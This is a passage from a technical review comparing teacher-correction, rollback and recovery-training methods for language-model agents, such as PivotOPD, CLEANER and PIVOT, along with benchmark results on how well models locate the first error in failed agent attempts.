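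The objection is weaker against the two methods for software agents. Their labels are complete actions, including the teacher's reasoning, so a correction that starts with "Wait" continues to its end. In on-policy expert corrections, the teacher also carries out the steps that follow. In Li and colleagues' version of DAgger, the environment executes the teacher's action at least 60% of the time, so the next label usually builds on the correction. Executing the teacher's actions this often limits how far the student can stray, but it also keeps the labels coherent. If the student always acted, as in DAgger's later rounds with $\beta = 0$, it could hold on to the tomato for ten turns and receive the label "put down the tomato" ten times.

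PIVOT (a different method from PivotRL) provides good evidence that supervising the student's own states helps even without a search for errors. The student begins a puzzle, the teacher writes the next section, and the student finishes. Training combines reinforcement learning with distillation on the teacher's section. When the teacher stepped in after 512 tokens instead of at the start, accuracy rose from 14.8% to 19.3% on Minesweeper and from 45.9% to 50.7% on Survo, a number puzzle. When Yang and colleagues replaced the student's opening with one written by the teacher, Minesweeper performance fell substantially, so the benefit seems to come from correcting the student's own work. Waiting too long can cancel this benefit. When the teacher stepped in after 2,048 tokens, Minesweeper accuracy was 12.5%, partly because more attempts ran out of space.

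### What the teacher costs

Skipping the search for errors doesn't necessarily reduce the teacher's work. The table gives estimated teacher calls for one 40-turn attempt. The figures for Speculative Rollback Correction come from the earlier cost model, with student error rates of 10% and 36%.

| Method | Teacher calls | Output of each call |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 40 | One action |
| DAgger | 40 | One action |
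| On-policy expert corrections | About 25 | One action |
| Speculative Rollback Correction, $K = 3$ | About 19–34 | A review or a correction |
| SCoRe | 1–2 per correction | An error location, a new step or both |
| LEAP | 1 if the attempt fails | Reasoning and actions for all 40 turns |

On-policy expert corrections need about 25 teacher turns per attempt because the handover comes at turn 15 on average. In the 32B experiment, 62% of the attempts on the main set of tasks passed the tests, which works out to about 40 teacher turns per successful attempt. Behaviour cloning also needs more teacher turns per successful attempt if the program discards failed attempts.

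LEAP needs the fewest calls, but each call produces a lot of text. The version in the Speculative Rollback Correction experiments used about 27 calls per task, far more than the original prompts require. The reported reduction in teacher queries therefore wouldn't hold against LEAP as Choudhury and Sodhi designed it.

Rewriting a whole attempt takes only one call, but generating the new text can still be slow. Rewriting increased total training time from 5 hours 20 minutes to 9 hours for the 4B student with a separate teacher. For the 8B student that taught itself, total time fell from 9 hours 40 minutes to 9 hours 20 minutes because training on the shorter texts was much faster.

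## Leaving the mistake in place and teaching recovery

On-policy expert corrections teach some recovery as a by-product, because the teacher starts from whatever situation the student has created. Other researchers make recovery the main goal, because a deployed agent will still make mistakes and usually can't roll back. An email agent, for example, can't unsend a message. If rollback has removed every mistake from the training data, the student has had no practice recovering from one.

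Suppose a student has a 2% chance of a serious mistake at each of 30 steps, and that attempts without one always succeed. It will make at least one serious mistake in 45% of its attempts. If it still completes a fifth of those, its success rate is 64%. Halving the error rate would raise this to 79%. Keeping the error rate at 2% but completing three fifths of the attempts with mistakes would raise it to 82%. Prevention and recovery are partly substitutes, so the same improvement in recovery would add only 10 points, rather than 18, if the error rate were 1%.

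Current agents have plenty of room to improve at recovering from errors. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 attempts that contained errors. Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks when they recovered from every error, 20.6% when they recovered from none, and 18.0% when they recovered from only some. These figures don't prove that recovery caused success, since errors may be easier to repair in easy tasks. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) found that agents operating a computer lack both the tendency and the ability to recover unaided.

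In the household tasks that He and colleagues studied, the first setback in a failed attempt typically came between turns 8 and 12 of 30. The agents then continued for another 18 to 21 turns on average without recovering. Most of these situations were recoverable, since supplying the right action for two turns after the mistake rescued about as many attempts as correcting the mistake itself. The agents could see only their last five turns, which may explain some of the wasted turns.

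### Why the student's own attempts teach little recovery

Reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation both train on what the student does, so if the student almost never takes the action that would repair a mistake, they have few examples of that repair to learn from.

Suppose the student in the egg example is holding the tomato. It puts the tomato in the microwave with probability 99.9% and puts it down with probability 0.1%. In eight attempts that all reach this state, the chance that the student takes the right action at least once is $1 - 0.999^8$, or 0.8%. If all eight attempts fail, the student learns nothing from them under GRPO.

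Distillation has a related problem, which depends on the direction of the KL divergence. Write $p(a)$ for the student's probability of action $a$ and $q(a)$ for the probability in the distribution it should imitate. The two directions are

$$\text{reverse: } D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}, \qquad \text{forward: } D(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_a q(a)\log\frac{q(a)}{p(a)}.$$

A program can estimate reverse KL from the student's own attempts, whereas the examples for forward KL have to come from the target distribution.

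A language model gives every option a raw score and then converts the scores into probabilities. One step of training on reverse KL raises the score of action $a$ in proportion to

$$p(a)\left[\log\frac{q(a)}{p(a)} + D(p\,\|\,q)\right],$$

while forward KL raises it in proportion to $q(a) - p(a)$. The factor $p(a)$ in front makes the reverse update tiny for a rare action, however good the action is. If the target puts the tomato down with probability 90%, the updates are:

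| Student's probability of putting the tomato down | Chance of seeing it in 8 tries | Reverse KL update | Forward KL update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.009 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 0.07 | 0.89 |
| 10% | 57% | 0.40 | 0.80 |

At 0.1%, the forward update is about 100 times as large. At 10%, it is only twice as large.

He and colleagues observed something similar when they trained an 8B student with ordinary on-policy distillation. At the turns where the untrained student had made its first setback, the median probability of the recorded mistake fell from 99.9% to below 0.001%. But the probability of the best action stayed below 1% at every such turn, so the student had mostly learned to replace the mistake with another action that wasn't the best. The overall failure rate fell from 79% to 56%, while the rate of failures with a setback fell only from 51% to 49%.

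### How PivotOPD works

PivotOPD, the method that He and colleagues propose, combines prevention and recovery:

1. The student attempts each task eight times.
2. A teacher model reads each finished attempt, knowing whether it succeeded, and names a better action at up to five turns (two in search tasks). Turns where the student did something else count as mistakes. In failed household attempts with a setback, the teacher usually flagged a turn at or next to the first one.
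3. For prevention, the program gives a frozen copy of the student the better action as a hint. The hint presents the action as a reasonable approach and asks the copy to reason towards it in its own words. The copy then rescores the response that the student originally wrote, and a reverse KL loss moves the student away from the mistake.
4. For recovery, the program leaves the mistake in place. The teacher names the best next action from the resulting state, and the hinted copy writes a full response that leads to it. The program discards the response if it mentions the hint. The student trains on the rest without seeing the hint, using an approximation to forward KL that limits the size of each update.
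5. The program can repeat step 4 for up to $K$ turns, carrying out each recovery action to reach the next state. The experiments tried values of $K$ from 0 to 3.
6. Training combines both losses with ordinary reinforcement learning on the outcome.

In the egg example, the prevention loss would train the student to take the egg at turn 3. The recovery loss would train it to put down the tomato at turn 4, with the wrong choice still in its history.

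In steps 3 and 4, the hinted copy of the student writes the text, and the larger model supplies only the action. The training text therefore stays close to the student's usual style. It also avoids the conflicting labels described earlier, because each response carries out its correction in full.

The right $K$ depends on how many unlikely actions a recovery needs. If it needs three, each with a probability of at most 10%, the untrained student has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing them all. If the teacher guides the first two, that upper limit rises to 1 in 10. Two recovery turns worked best on household tasks, and one on shopping and search.

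One recovery turn also takes much less time than two. It starts from a state that the student has already reached, so there is no need to restore the environment. On household tasks, one turn ($K = 1$) added 12% to the time for each training step and two turns ($K = 2$) added 94%, not counting the time the teacher took to read the attempts.

### What PivotOPD gains from each part

He and colleagues tested the method on ALFWorld (the household tasks), on questions that require a search engine, and on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved or questions answered correctly, averaged over three training runs. The best of the 13 rival methods varies by column.

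| Student and training | ALFWorld | Search questions | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, untrained | 12.4 | 25.6 | 4.6 |
| 1.7B, GRPO | 42.7 | 37.7 | 57.0 |
| 1.7B, best rival | 68.2 | 38.6 | 68.0 |
| 1.7B, PivotOPD | 73.7 | 44.5 | 76.6 |
| 8B, untrained | 21.3 | 18.4 | 7.0 |
| 8B, GRPO | 35.3 | 37.5 | 75.0 |
| 8B, best rival | 90.8 | 45.6 | 79.7 |
| 8B, PivotOPD | 93.0 | 47.4 | 81.9 |

The gains are clearest for the smaller student, the 8B model. Its 2.2-point lead on ALFWorld amounts to about six of the 274 test tasks. The student scored 10.2 points lower on ALFWorld when it named the better actions itself instead of getting them from the larger teacher.

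PivotOPD also raised a different student's score on SWE-bench Verified by 3.2 points, compared with 0.2 for ordinary distillation. This result isn't evidence about recovery, because the software experiment used $K = 0$. The teacher also didn't look for the first error, since it reviewed only the final action of one failed attempt per group.

To separate the two parts, He and colleagues trained the 1.7B student on ALFWorld with one part at a time:

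| Training | All tasks (%) | Heating an object (%) | Placing two objects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention only | 72.5 | 70.2 | 43.4 |
| Recovery only | 64.7 | 40.9 | 76.2 |
| Recovery with reverse KL, plus prevention | 64.5 | 50.0 | 43.4 |
| Full PivotOPD | 73.7 | 72.6 | 58.5 |

Prevention alone comes within 1.2 points of the full method, too small a gap to show that recovery adds anything to the average. But the prevention-only version gave the prevention loss 100 times its usual weight to make it a stronger baseline, so its score shows how well prevention can do by itself, not what the full method would lose without recovery. The results by task type are also erratic. Recovery alone was by far the best at placing two objects and the worst at heating.

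Recovery looks more valuable in the validation scores, which He and colleagues used to choose $K$. Compared with prevention only, the best $K$ raised the top validation score by 5.4 points on ALFWorld, 2.4 on search questions and 21.5 on WebShop. These are the best scores reached at any point in training on 128 or 256 tasks, so they probably overstate the benefit of the chosen $K$ somewhat, but a 21.5-point gain is hard to attribute to selection alone. Going from one recovery turn to three lowered the final WebShop score by 7.8 points, so more recovery training wasn't always better.

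The most direct test of recovery started 8B students just after each of 72 mistakes the untrained student had made. From there, the untrained student completed 8.3% of the tasks. Ordinary distillation raised this to 20.3%, training on prevention alone to 45.8%, and full PivotOPD to 72.7%. Training on recovery therefore works, and its effect on this test is much larger than the 1.2-point gain in overall success with the smaller student.

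The two results are compatible. A student that has learned to avoid most mistakes seldom needs to recover, so a 27-point improvement in recovery adds only 2.7 points if one attempt in ten goes wrong. The test also used the untrained student's mistakes, which a trained student may rarely make.

The large gain from prevention only shows that prevention and recovery training overlap. The teacher can flag several turns in one attempt, and the later ones often come after an earlier mistake, so learning to prevent a second mistake at those turns is also practice in recovery. The experiments support using both, with more to gain from recovery training in tasks where mistakes remain common after prevention training.

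### Keeping the error but not training on it

Recovery training can also use ordinary imitation. The error stays in the trajectory, followed by a reflection and a correction, and the loss ignores the wrong step. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking*, tested this on household tasks, online shopping and simulated science experiments. Their method works as follows:

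1. The student, Llama 2 7B, clones half of a set of successful expert trajectories.
2. It attempts the tasks from the other half. After each step, a 110-billion-parameter teacher sees the action and its result and judges whether the action was right.
3. If it was wrong, the teacher writes the next step in the student's voice. This step explains the error and takes an action to repair it. The student then continues.
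4. The program keeps successful attempts that include a correction and have at most two errors (one in the shopping tasks).
5. The original model trains again on the first half of the expert data and these new trajectories.

In one shopping task, the student was looking for a beige bath brush but clicked on green. The next step contained a note that green didn't match the request, followed by a click on beige. The student trained on that step but not on the click on green.

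With $\delta_t = 0$ for a wrong step and 1 for any other, the loss on these trajectories is

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \delta_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big],$$

where $a_t$ includes the student's written reasoning. The wrong action remains part of every later state $s_t$, so the student learns what to do after the error without learning to make it.

| Training data | Average reward (maximum 1) |
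|---|---|
| Half of the expert trajectories | 0.624 |
| All of the expert trajectories | 0.636 |
| Half, plus 708 with corrections, no masking | 0.665 |
| Half, plus 708 with corrections, errors masked | 0.672 |

Most of the gain comes from the corrected trajectories; masking adds only 0.007. On household tasks in familiar settings, the student did better without masking (0.816 against 0.716), a difference of 14 of 140 tasks, or about two standard errors. Chen and colleagues suggest that these tasks tolerate wrong actions, so a student that has trained on errors may explore more. Masking helped most on unfamiliar science tasks, where it raised the reward from 0.576 to 0.660. The whole method helped newer students less, with gains of 0.013 for Llama 3 8B and 0.006 for Mistral 7B.

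Developers of software agents have found masking more useful. *SWE-Mirror* (2025) compared it with deleting every turn that contained an error. Masking did better with both 7B and 32B students, and the gap widened with more training data. However, deleting turns from a finished record differs somewhat from rollback, because the agent wrote the later turns after seeing the error and they may refer to deleted text. After a rollback, the student continues from a restored state, so its history stays consistent.

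Some errors by software agents are also easy to find. *SWE-Lego* (2026) searches the terminal output for error messages and masks the responses that caused them, which improved results by more than 2 points. It makes an exception for errors from running tests or reproducing a bug, since those are often part of the job. Like other checks for illegal actions, this search would miss a mistake like taking the tomato.

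The failed part can also be much longer than one step. In *ReTerm* (2026), a teacher continues from where the student's failed attempt at a terminal task ended. The student trains only on the teacher's text, with its whole failed attempt as context. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) trained a computer-use agent on 8,577 successful recoveries and found that recovery training can also improve ordinary attempts. When the agent started tasks from the beginning, the share it solved at least once in three tries rose from 9.2% to 24.5%. The agent still struggled to recover fully when it took over long after the error.

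### Removing failed tool calls: CLEANER

In *CLEANER*, Xu, Chen and Li (2026) take the opposite view of errors in training data. Their students run Python code to solve maths, science and programming problems, and are trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for the final answer. If an attempt succeeds after three failed pieces of code, the reward reinforces the failures along with the solution. Error messages also fill up the student's context and may distract it.

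When code fails to run, the student sees the error and gets up to three more tries. If one of them runs, the program removes the failed code and the error message from the record before training, as if the working code had come first. When the two versions of the code are similar, it keeps the original reasoning and replaces only the code, because the error was probably minor. When they differ a lot, it replaces the reasoning too. The process uses no teacher, and it leaves in code that runs but computes the wrong thing.

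The same rewriting can also run during tests, so the table for the 4B student shows both settings:

| Score (%) | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 66.7 | 59.4 | 56.9 | 26.6 |
| CLEANER, no rewriting at test time | 72.1 | 64.6 | 59.8 | 26.6 |
| CLEANER, rewriting at test time | 72.7 | 67.1 | 60.2 | 26.8 |

AIME is a maths competition, GPQA tests graduate-level science and LiveCodeBench tests programming. Xu and colleagues use the last row for their main results, but the middle row better measures what the student learned. It shows clear gains in maths, a smaller gain in science and none on this version of LiveCodeBench.

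The learning rate accounts for some of CLEANER's gain in maths. At half the learning rate, its lead over ordinary reinforcement learning on AIME 2025 fell from 7.7 points to 0.9 (64.2% against 63.3%). Its lead on AIME 2024 shrank less, to 3.9 points. Each competition has only 30 problems.

Cleaning also creates a problem like that of a teacher with hidden information. The student wrote the working code after reading the error message, but it looks like a first attempt in the cleaned record. If the message showed that a library was missing, the student trains to avoid that library for no visible reason. Masking the failed calls would stop the reward from reinforcing them while keeping the error message in the record, but the experiments don't include that comparison.

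Xu and colleagues also left 30% of the trajectories for their 7B student uncleaned so that it would keep its ability to debug. With this mixture, its scores rose by 4.4 points on AIME 2024, 3.7 on AIME 2025 and 4.1 on GPQA. They also tried training the student directly against the failed code. This made it slightly better at repairing code, but it didn't solve more problems, and training eventually collapsed.

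CLEANER's results are compatible with those for masked errors. A failed Python call usually does no lasting damage, and the error message often shows what to fix. The student can already recover from many such errors, so it gains more from learning to avoid them than from further practice in repairing them. Recovery is harder for an agent that has bought the wrong product or deleted a file, and CLEANER's tests don't include such cases.

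### Handing over after a fixed number of words: PIVOT

PIVOT, the method of Yang and colleagues in which the teacher writes the middle of an attempt, also leaves early mistakes in the context because it doesn't check the student's opening for errors. The teacher steps in on two of every eight attempts, always after 512 tokens, and writes up to 4,096 tokens on logic puzzles or 8,192 on maths problems. The reward for a correct answer applies to the whole attempt, so PIVOT, unlike masking, can reinforce an error in the opening if the teacher later corrects it.

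PIVOT raised a 1.7B student's average accuracy on three kinds of hard logic puzzle from almost zero to 35.6%. The best competing method, which combined reinforcement learning with distillation on the student's own attempts, reached 19.5%. The gain was much smaller on hard maths problems, where PIVOT's 4B student scored 23.1%, compared with 22.1% for the best competing method and 20.7% for reinforcement learning alone.

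Longer demonstrations worked better than shorter ones. With the same total amount of teacher text, two sections of about 4,000 tokens each gave 50.7% on Survo, while eight of about 1,000 tokens each gave 33.5%. A short section may end before the teacher has shown how to complete the repair.

It is unclear how much of PIVOT's gain comes from recovery, because 512 tokens is often too early for a serious mistake. In one Survo puzzle that Yang and colleagues traced, the student began by mostly copying out the grid and stating the rules. The teacher then filled all ten empty cells using the student's notation, and the student finished correctly in all four tries. When the teacher wrote the opening itself, it filled only two cells before handing over and left the student with unfamiliar notation. The student then failed all four times, though the teacher could still finish from the same point.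 The teacher had no mistake to repair in this puzzle, and the benefit seems to have come from building on work that the student could follow.

PIVOT and PivotOPD also got better results from opposite directions of the KL divergence. PIVOT's student scored 35.6% on the puzzles with reverse KL and 24.5% with forward KL, whereas switching recovery to reverse KL lowered PivotOPD's ALFWorld score from 73.7% to 64.5%. This is probably because PIVOT's teacher writes the correction with either loss, so the student always trains on text that makes it. In PivotOPD, reverse KL can only reweight responses the student already produces, and these rarely include the recovery.

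## Does it matter which step is corrected?

Students have improved when a teacher corrected their first error, took over at a random turn or taught them to recover. We can't tell from these gains whether the choice of step matters, because the methods also differ in their data, rewards and teachers. A cleaner test is to take one failed attempt, change a single step and let the same student continue from there.

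### Replaying the same failures

He and colleagues ran this test on household tasks, where a planning program that sees the whole room can compute the shortest remaining solution. Three Qwen3 models attempted 140 tasks each. Of the 262 failed attempts, 155 contained a setback. The replays used the 72 such failures of the smallest model, Qwen3-8B. Executing the recorded actions again reproduced the original outcome in all 420 attempts, so the replays started from the right states. The student then continued under one of six conditions, four to eight times per attempt:

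| Condition | Success (%) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The mistake stays and the student continues alone | 8.2 | 3.8–13.0 |
| The student chooses again at the first setback | 6.9 | 2.4–12.2 |
| The planner chooses the action at one later turn | 17.2 | 8.3–27.5 |
| The planner chooses the action at the first setback | 59.0 | 48.3–69.8 |
| The mistake stays and the planner chooses the next two actions | 58.3 | 47.6–69.1 |
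| The mistake stays and the planner chooses the next three actions | 62.2 | 51.4–72.9 |

The first two rows test whether the student does better by chance when it retries the same decision. It did not, because it nearly always made the same choice again. Rolling back therefore helps here only if someone also supplies a better action.

The third row shows whether any good action would have worked as well. He and colleagues used the planner's action at a random turn that was not a setback. They counted only the 51 attempts where that turn came after the mistake, because an earlier action could have prevented the mistake. A later correction leaves the student less time to finish, but this probably explains little of the difference, because correcting the first setback worked about equally well (57–63%) whether the setback came early or late.

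The choice of step matters a great deal. One good action at the first setback rescued more than three times as many attempts as one at a later turn. But the state after the mistake was usually recoverable too, since two good actions from there worked just as well as preventing the mistake. For these tasks, taking two good actions after the mistake is therefore an alternative to rollback that doesn't require restoring an earlier state.

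The replays show that it matters whether a correction replaces a harmful step, but they don't compare correcting the first harmful step with correcting the second. The later turns in the third row contained no setback, so the student's own action there may already have been fine. The recovery conditions also used at least two good actions, while the later-turn condition used one, so some of the difference between 17.2% and 58.3% may come from the number of corrections and not from their timing.

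How often a state is recoverable also depends on the task. When the teacher in *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* took over from late states in attempts that the student had gone on to fail, it rescued 45% of the household attempts, 52% of the simulated science experiments, and only 14% of the online shopping attempts.

Even perfect correction of the first setback has a limited effect. Qwen3-8B failed 111 of its 140 tasks, and 39 of those failures contained no setback. Correcting the first setback in the other 72 would rescue about 42 of them and raise the success rate from 21% to 51%.

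Ordinary on-policy distillation, which supervises every turn, cut Qwen3-8B's failures without a setback from 28% of all tasks to about 6%, but it hardly reduced the failures with a setback. Supervising every turn and correcting the first error therefore seem to help with different failures, at least on these tasks.

### Training on random turns

Corrections that rescue an attempt may not train a better student, so He and colleagues also tested the choice of turn in training. They trained a 1.7B student with their method, PivotOPD, but moved the teacher's hints to random turns and kept the budget the same. This student solved 62.6% of the household tasks, compared with 73.7% when the hints came at the turns the teacher had flagged. Reinforcement learning without a teacher reached 42.7%, so random hints still gave nearly two thirds of the full improvement.

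The test may overstate how much a hint's location matters. He and colleagues write that they used "the same hints" at random turns. If they reused the hints unchanged, the student may have seen an action meant for one turn at another turn where it made no sense. However, another variant suggests that location matters more than the exact advice. When the hints stayed at the flagged turns but gave a general prompt to reflect instead of naming an action, the student still solved 71.9% of the tasks.

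In *SteerDistill*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) compared several places for correction. The student was a *quantised* model, stored in less precise numbers so that it takes fewer computing resources to run, and the teacher was the full-precision version of the same model. A program compares the student's failed attempt with a successful teacher attempt and finds the first turn where their effects on the environment differ. It restores the state before that turn, and the teacher writes a hint. The student gets up to four tries, and the program accepts a try if its effect matches the teacher's. As in the replays, retrying without help rarely worked. Within four tries, the student found a correct action at 9.6% of these turns without hints and at 82.3% with them.

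*OpenMobile* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of choosing when a stronger model should take over from a student model that operates Android phones. In one version, a monitor switches to the stronger model when the student strays. In the other, control passes between the two models at random when they disagree about the next action. Both versions leave mistakes in the history instead of rolling back, and train only on the stronger model's steps.

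| Score (%) | Baseline | Random turns | Located errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks, He and colleagues | 42.7 | 62.6 | 73.7 |
| Tool use, Cui and colleagues | 44.4 | 43.5 | 46.8 |
| Phone tasks, Cheng and colleagues | 44.8 | 45.1 | 48.3 |

The baseline is reinforcement learning in the first row, distillation at every turn in the second, and cloning the stronger model's attempts in the third. Correcting the located error beat correcting a random turn in all three rows, by 3.2 to 11.1 points. In the tool-use test, correcting random turns was slightly worse than correcting none.

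The two smaller gaps need some caution. On the phone benchmark, the 3.2-point gap is about four of 116 tasks, though the reported spreads are only about one point. Attempts with the monitor also contained more recoveries, averaging 1.56 compared with 0.64 for random switching, so the benefit may come from giving the student more examples of recovery.

In the tool-use test, random corrections also lowered the score on one group of single-turn problems, from 88.3% to 85.2%. These problems have no earlier or later step to choose between, so part of the overall gap seems to reflect the general quality of the training data. Cui and colleagues give no error bars for this comparison.

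None of these experiments compares first-error, random and every-step correction using the same total teacher work. He et al. matched the budget only between random and flagged turns. The tool-use baseline supervises every turn but doesn't include the extra work of writing hints and checking new attempts.

### Harm is a better guide than disagreement

Cui and colleagues also tried correcting the first turn where the student's action differed from the teacher's, even if both actions had the same effect. The score fell from 46.8% to 45.0%, which supports the earlier argument that correcting every departure punishes valid alternatives. Comparing effects is still an imperfect test for harm, since a different but equally good route also produces different effects.

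Disagreement between the teacher's and student's probabilities also appears to be a poor guide to which step to correct. *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* tests FutureBridge, a method in which the teacher intervenes where the two models disagree most. FutureBridge beat ordinary every-turn distillation in five of twelve combinations of student and environment, by at most 1.4 points, and did worse in the other seven, by up to 8.0 points. Each result comes from a single training run.

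Correcting the right step is also not enough if the correction is bad. When Cui and colleagues stopped checking whether the student's new action had the intended effect, the score fell to 42.2%, below the 43.5% for checked corrections at random turns.

### Conflicting results on random handover

Lauffer and colleagues found that handing over to the teacher at a random turn beat ordinary imitation on software bugs, even though this should waste much of the teacher's effort if it matters which step is corrected. *Speculative Rollback Correction for Quality-Diverse Web Agent Imitation* reports the opposite for web tasks.

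In the web experiments, a version of random handover scored 20.4% on WebArena-Infinity, below the 25.3% for imitating expert attempts. With 1,620 tasks, this gap is more than three standard errors. Random handover did worse on easy tasks (57.3% against 66.9%) and hard ones (6.3% against 11.5%), and about the same on medium ones. It also scored lower on WebArena-Lite (17.0% against 20.5%), but that difference is only about six tasks.

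The positive result is statistically weaker. Lauffer and colleagues' best student solved 40.0% of 500 software issues after training on 961 handover attempts and 2,000 ordinary teacher attempts. A student trained on 3,000 ordinary attempts solved 36.0%. The difference is 20 issues, or about 1.3 standard errors.

However, the two studies may not measure the same thing. The web result, like the LEAP score from the same experiments, may come from attempts in which the teacher helped, since it is reported with about 10 teacher queries in an average attempt of 18 steps. If so, 20.4% is the success rate of the student and teacher together, not of a student trained on those attempts.

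A low success rate during collection doesn't necessarily make the training data bad, because a program can discard the failures. In Lauffer and colleagues' 32B experiment, 62% of the mixed attempts passed the tests on the main set of bugs, but only 12% did on a harder set. About two thirds of the WebArena-Infinity tasks are in its hard category.

If the web score does come from a trained student, there are several other possible explanations:

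| | Software experiment, 32B student | Web experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Finding and fixing bugs with text commands | Using websites through screenshots |
| Student before handover training | 31.2% on SWE-bench Verified | 15.8% untrained or 25.3% after imitation; unclear which |
| Failed attempts | Discarded | Not described |
| Student's own turns | Masked | Not described |
| Repetitive attempts | Removed | Not described |
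| Ordinary teacher attempts | At least as many as handover attempts | Not described |

These details can reverse the result. Without masking, Lauffer and colleagues' 32B student did worse than ordinary imitation, and without the repetition filter it did about as well. A version that omitted either step could make random handover look useless even if the timing was fine.

The student's strength may also matter. Lauffer and colleagues chose students that were already fairly good at fixing bugs so that the opening turns would be useful. A weaker student is more likely to hand over a situation with little worth saving. It may also get stuck in loops, which would make the filter more important.

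In the web study's test on 100 tasks, random handover solved none, expert attempts solved all, and the student trained with Speculative Rollback Correction solved 74%, more than twice its rate on the full benchmark. These tasks are unrepresentative and seem to have been selected, perhaps because experts succeeded on them and random handover failed. The success rates are therefore not a fair comparison, and they don't settle whether it matters which step is corrected.

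In the web result, one version of random handover performed poorly on one collection of websites. Random timing may not be the cause, because Speculative Rollback Correction also restores earlier states, lets the teacher help repeatedly and uses the verifier during the attempt. The software result suggests that handover attempts can teach something that ordinary demonstrations don't. But Lauffer and colleagues didn't compare random turns with located errors, so their result isn't evidence that random turns are equally good.

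### Why a random turn often works

A random turn is often a reasonable place for the teacher to take over. In failed household attempts that included a setback, the first setback typically came around turn 10 of 30. About two thirds of the turns come after that point, so a teacher that starts at a random turn will usually have something to repair.

A teacher can often recover from an error without being told where it is. *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (2026) examined the histories from which teachers supervise three different students. Of the histories written by students, 83–85% contained an uncorrected error. The teacher noticed the error in 77–81% of these cases, and when it did, it took a suitable step 83–85% of the time, so it responded well to about two thirds of the errors. Only 14–19% of the histories written by the teacher contained such an error, which helps explain why more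 demonstrations teach little about recovery.

Random handover is also inexpensive. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) compares collecting more full demonstrations with letting the teacher take over at a random turn for only a few turns. On questions that require a search engine, random handover beat the best cloned student and reduced the estimated teacher cost by 20%. On terminal tasks, it reduced that cost by 83%. The estimates count all of the teacher's work, including attempts that the training program later discards.

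Very short corrections were not always enough. The benefit levelled off after two or three teacher turns on the search questions, while on household tasks five turns worked better than one. The replays suggest a similar pattern, since two good actions after a mistake rescued most attempts and a third added only about four points.

Calling the teacher only for attempts that the student had failed saved more of the teacher's time. On the search questions, this filter gave about the same accuracy as calling the teacher for all attempts, when both versions kept only the teacher's successes. It reduced teacher cost by 30% and training text by 36%. The filter needs a verifier but doesn't require judging individual steps. The experiments don't include a teacher that locates the first error. Such a teacher would have to read each failed attempt, and would need to improve the student enough to justify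 that work.

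## How reliably teachers find the first error

The value of having a teacher read a failed attempt depends on how often the teacher finds the first error. On recorded attempts by language agents, the best models tested so far identify the exact step about half the time when the record has around nine steps, and between a quarter and two fifths of the time when it has around 29. Some conditions make the error much easier to find, and a training method can still work when the teacher picks the wrong step fairly often.

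### Scores on Who&When

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a common test, the Who&When dataset, built from 184 failed attempts by systems in which several language models work together. The right answer for each attempt is the decisive step, the earliest one whose correction would have made the attempt succeed. Three experts identified these steps by reading the records, without rerunning the attempts. They spent about 84 hours labeling, were unsure of 15–30% of their labels and settled those by discussion.

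The table gives the percentage of attempts in which each method named the exact step.

| Method | Short records | Long records |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19.1 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o, reading the whole record at once | 13.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o, reading one step at a time | 15.3 | 8.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 38.8 | 19.0 |
| AgenTracer | 37.3 | 20.7 |
| FALAT | 46.0 | 29.1 |
| SOAP | 47.6 | 34.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4 | 35.7 |
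| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8 | 35.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0 | 39.3 |

The last three rows come from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Their percentages are consistent with a test set of 63 short records and 28 long ones, so Opus 4.8 beats Opus 5 on the long ones by a single record. The other rows use different parts of the dataset, and small differences between rows mean little. But the overall rise since 2025 is real. GPT-4o did worse than chance on the short records.

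*FALAT* (2026) searches backwards through the dependencies between steps. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model with 8 billion parameters, also called AgenTracer, specifically to find errors, using automatically produced labels. For a failed attempt, a larger model that knows the solution corrects one step at a time, and a program reruns the rest until a correction leads to success. For a successful attempt, the program damages one step and keeps the altered attempt if it then fails. AgenTracer receives a full reward for naming the exact step, 0.61 for missing by one and 0.14 for missing by two.

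A locator that is usually wrong about the exact step can still be useful. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues gave AgenTracer's written explanations to other agent systems before a new attempt, the systems' performance improved by 4.8–14.2%. However, those systems started again instead of rolling back to the step named in the explanation.

Scores on other datasets are similar or lower. Rahman and colleagues asked six strong models to find the first mistake in long coding attempts. On software bugs, accuracy ranged from 7.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 26.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On terminal tasks, it ranged from 22.7% to 32.3%, and GPT-5.5 scored highest. In *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), a plain prompt found the right step in only 2–4% of attempts, while a structured analysis of the agent's behaviour found it in 28–31%.

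A high score can also reflect where errors tend to occur rather than skill at finding them. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026) examined 116 faulty attempts and found that 68.1% of first errors were at the first tool call. Always guessing that step would therefore beat every score in the table above, while a random guess would be right about 7% of the time.

### Disagreement between people

These scores treat the human label as correct, but annotators often disagree. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), pairs of annotators chose the same step in 40% of 310 comparisons. In the other 185, their choices were within five steps of each other only 31 times.

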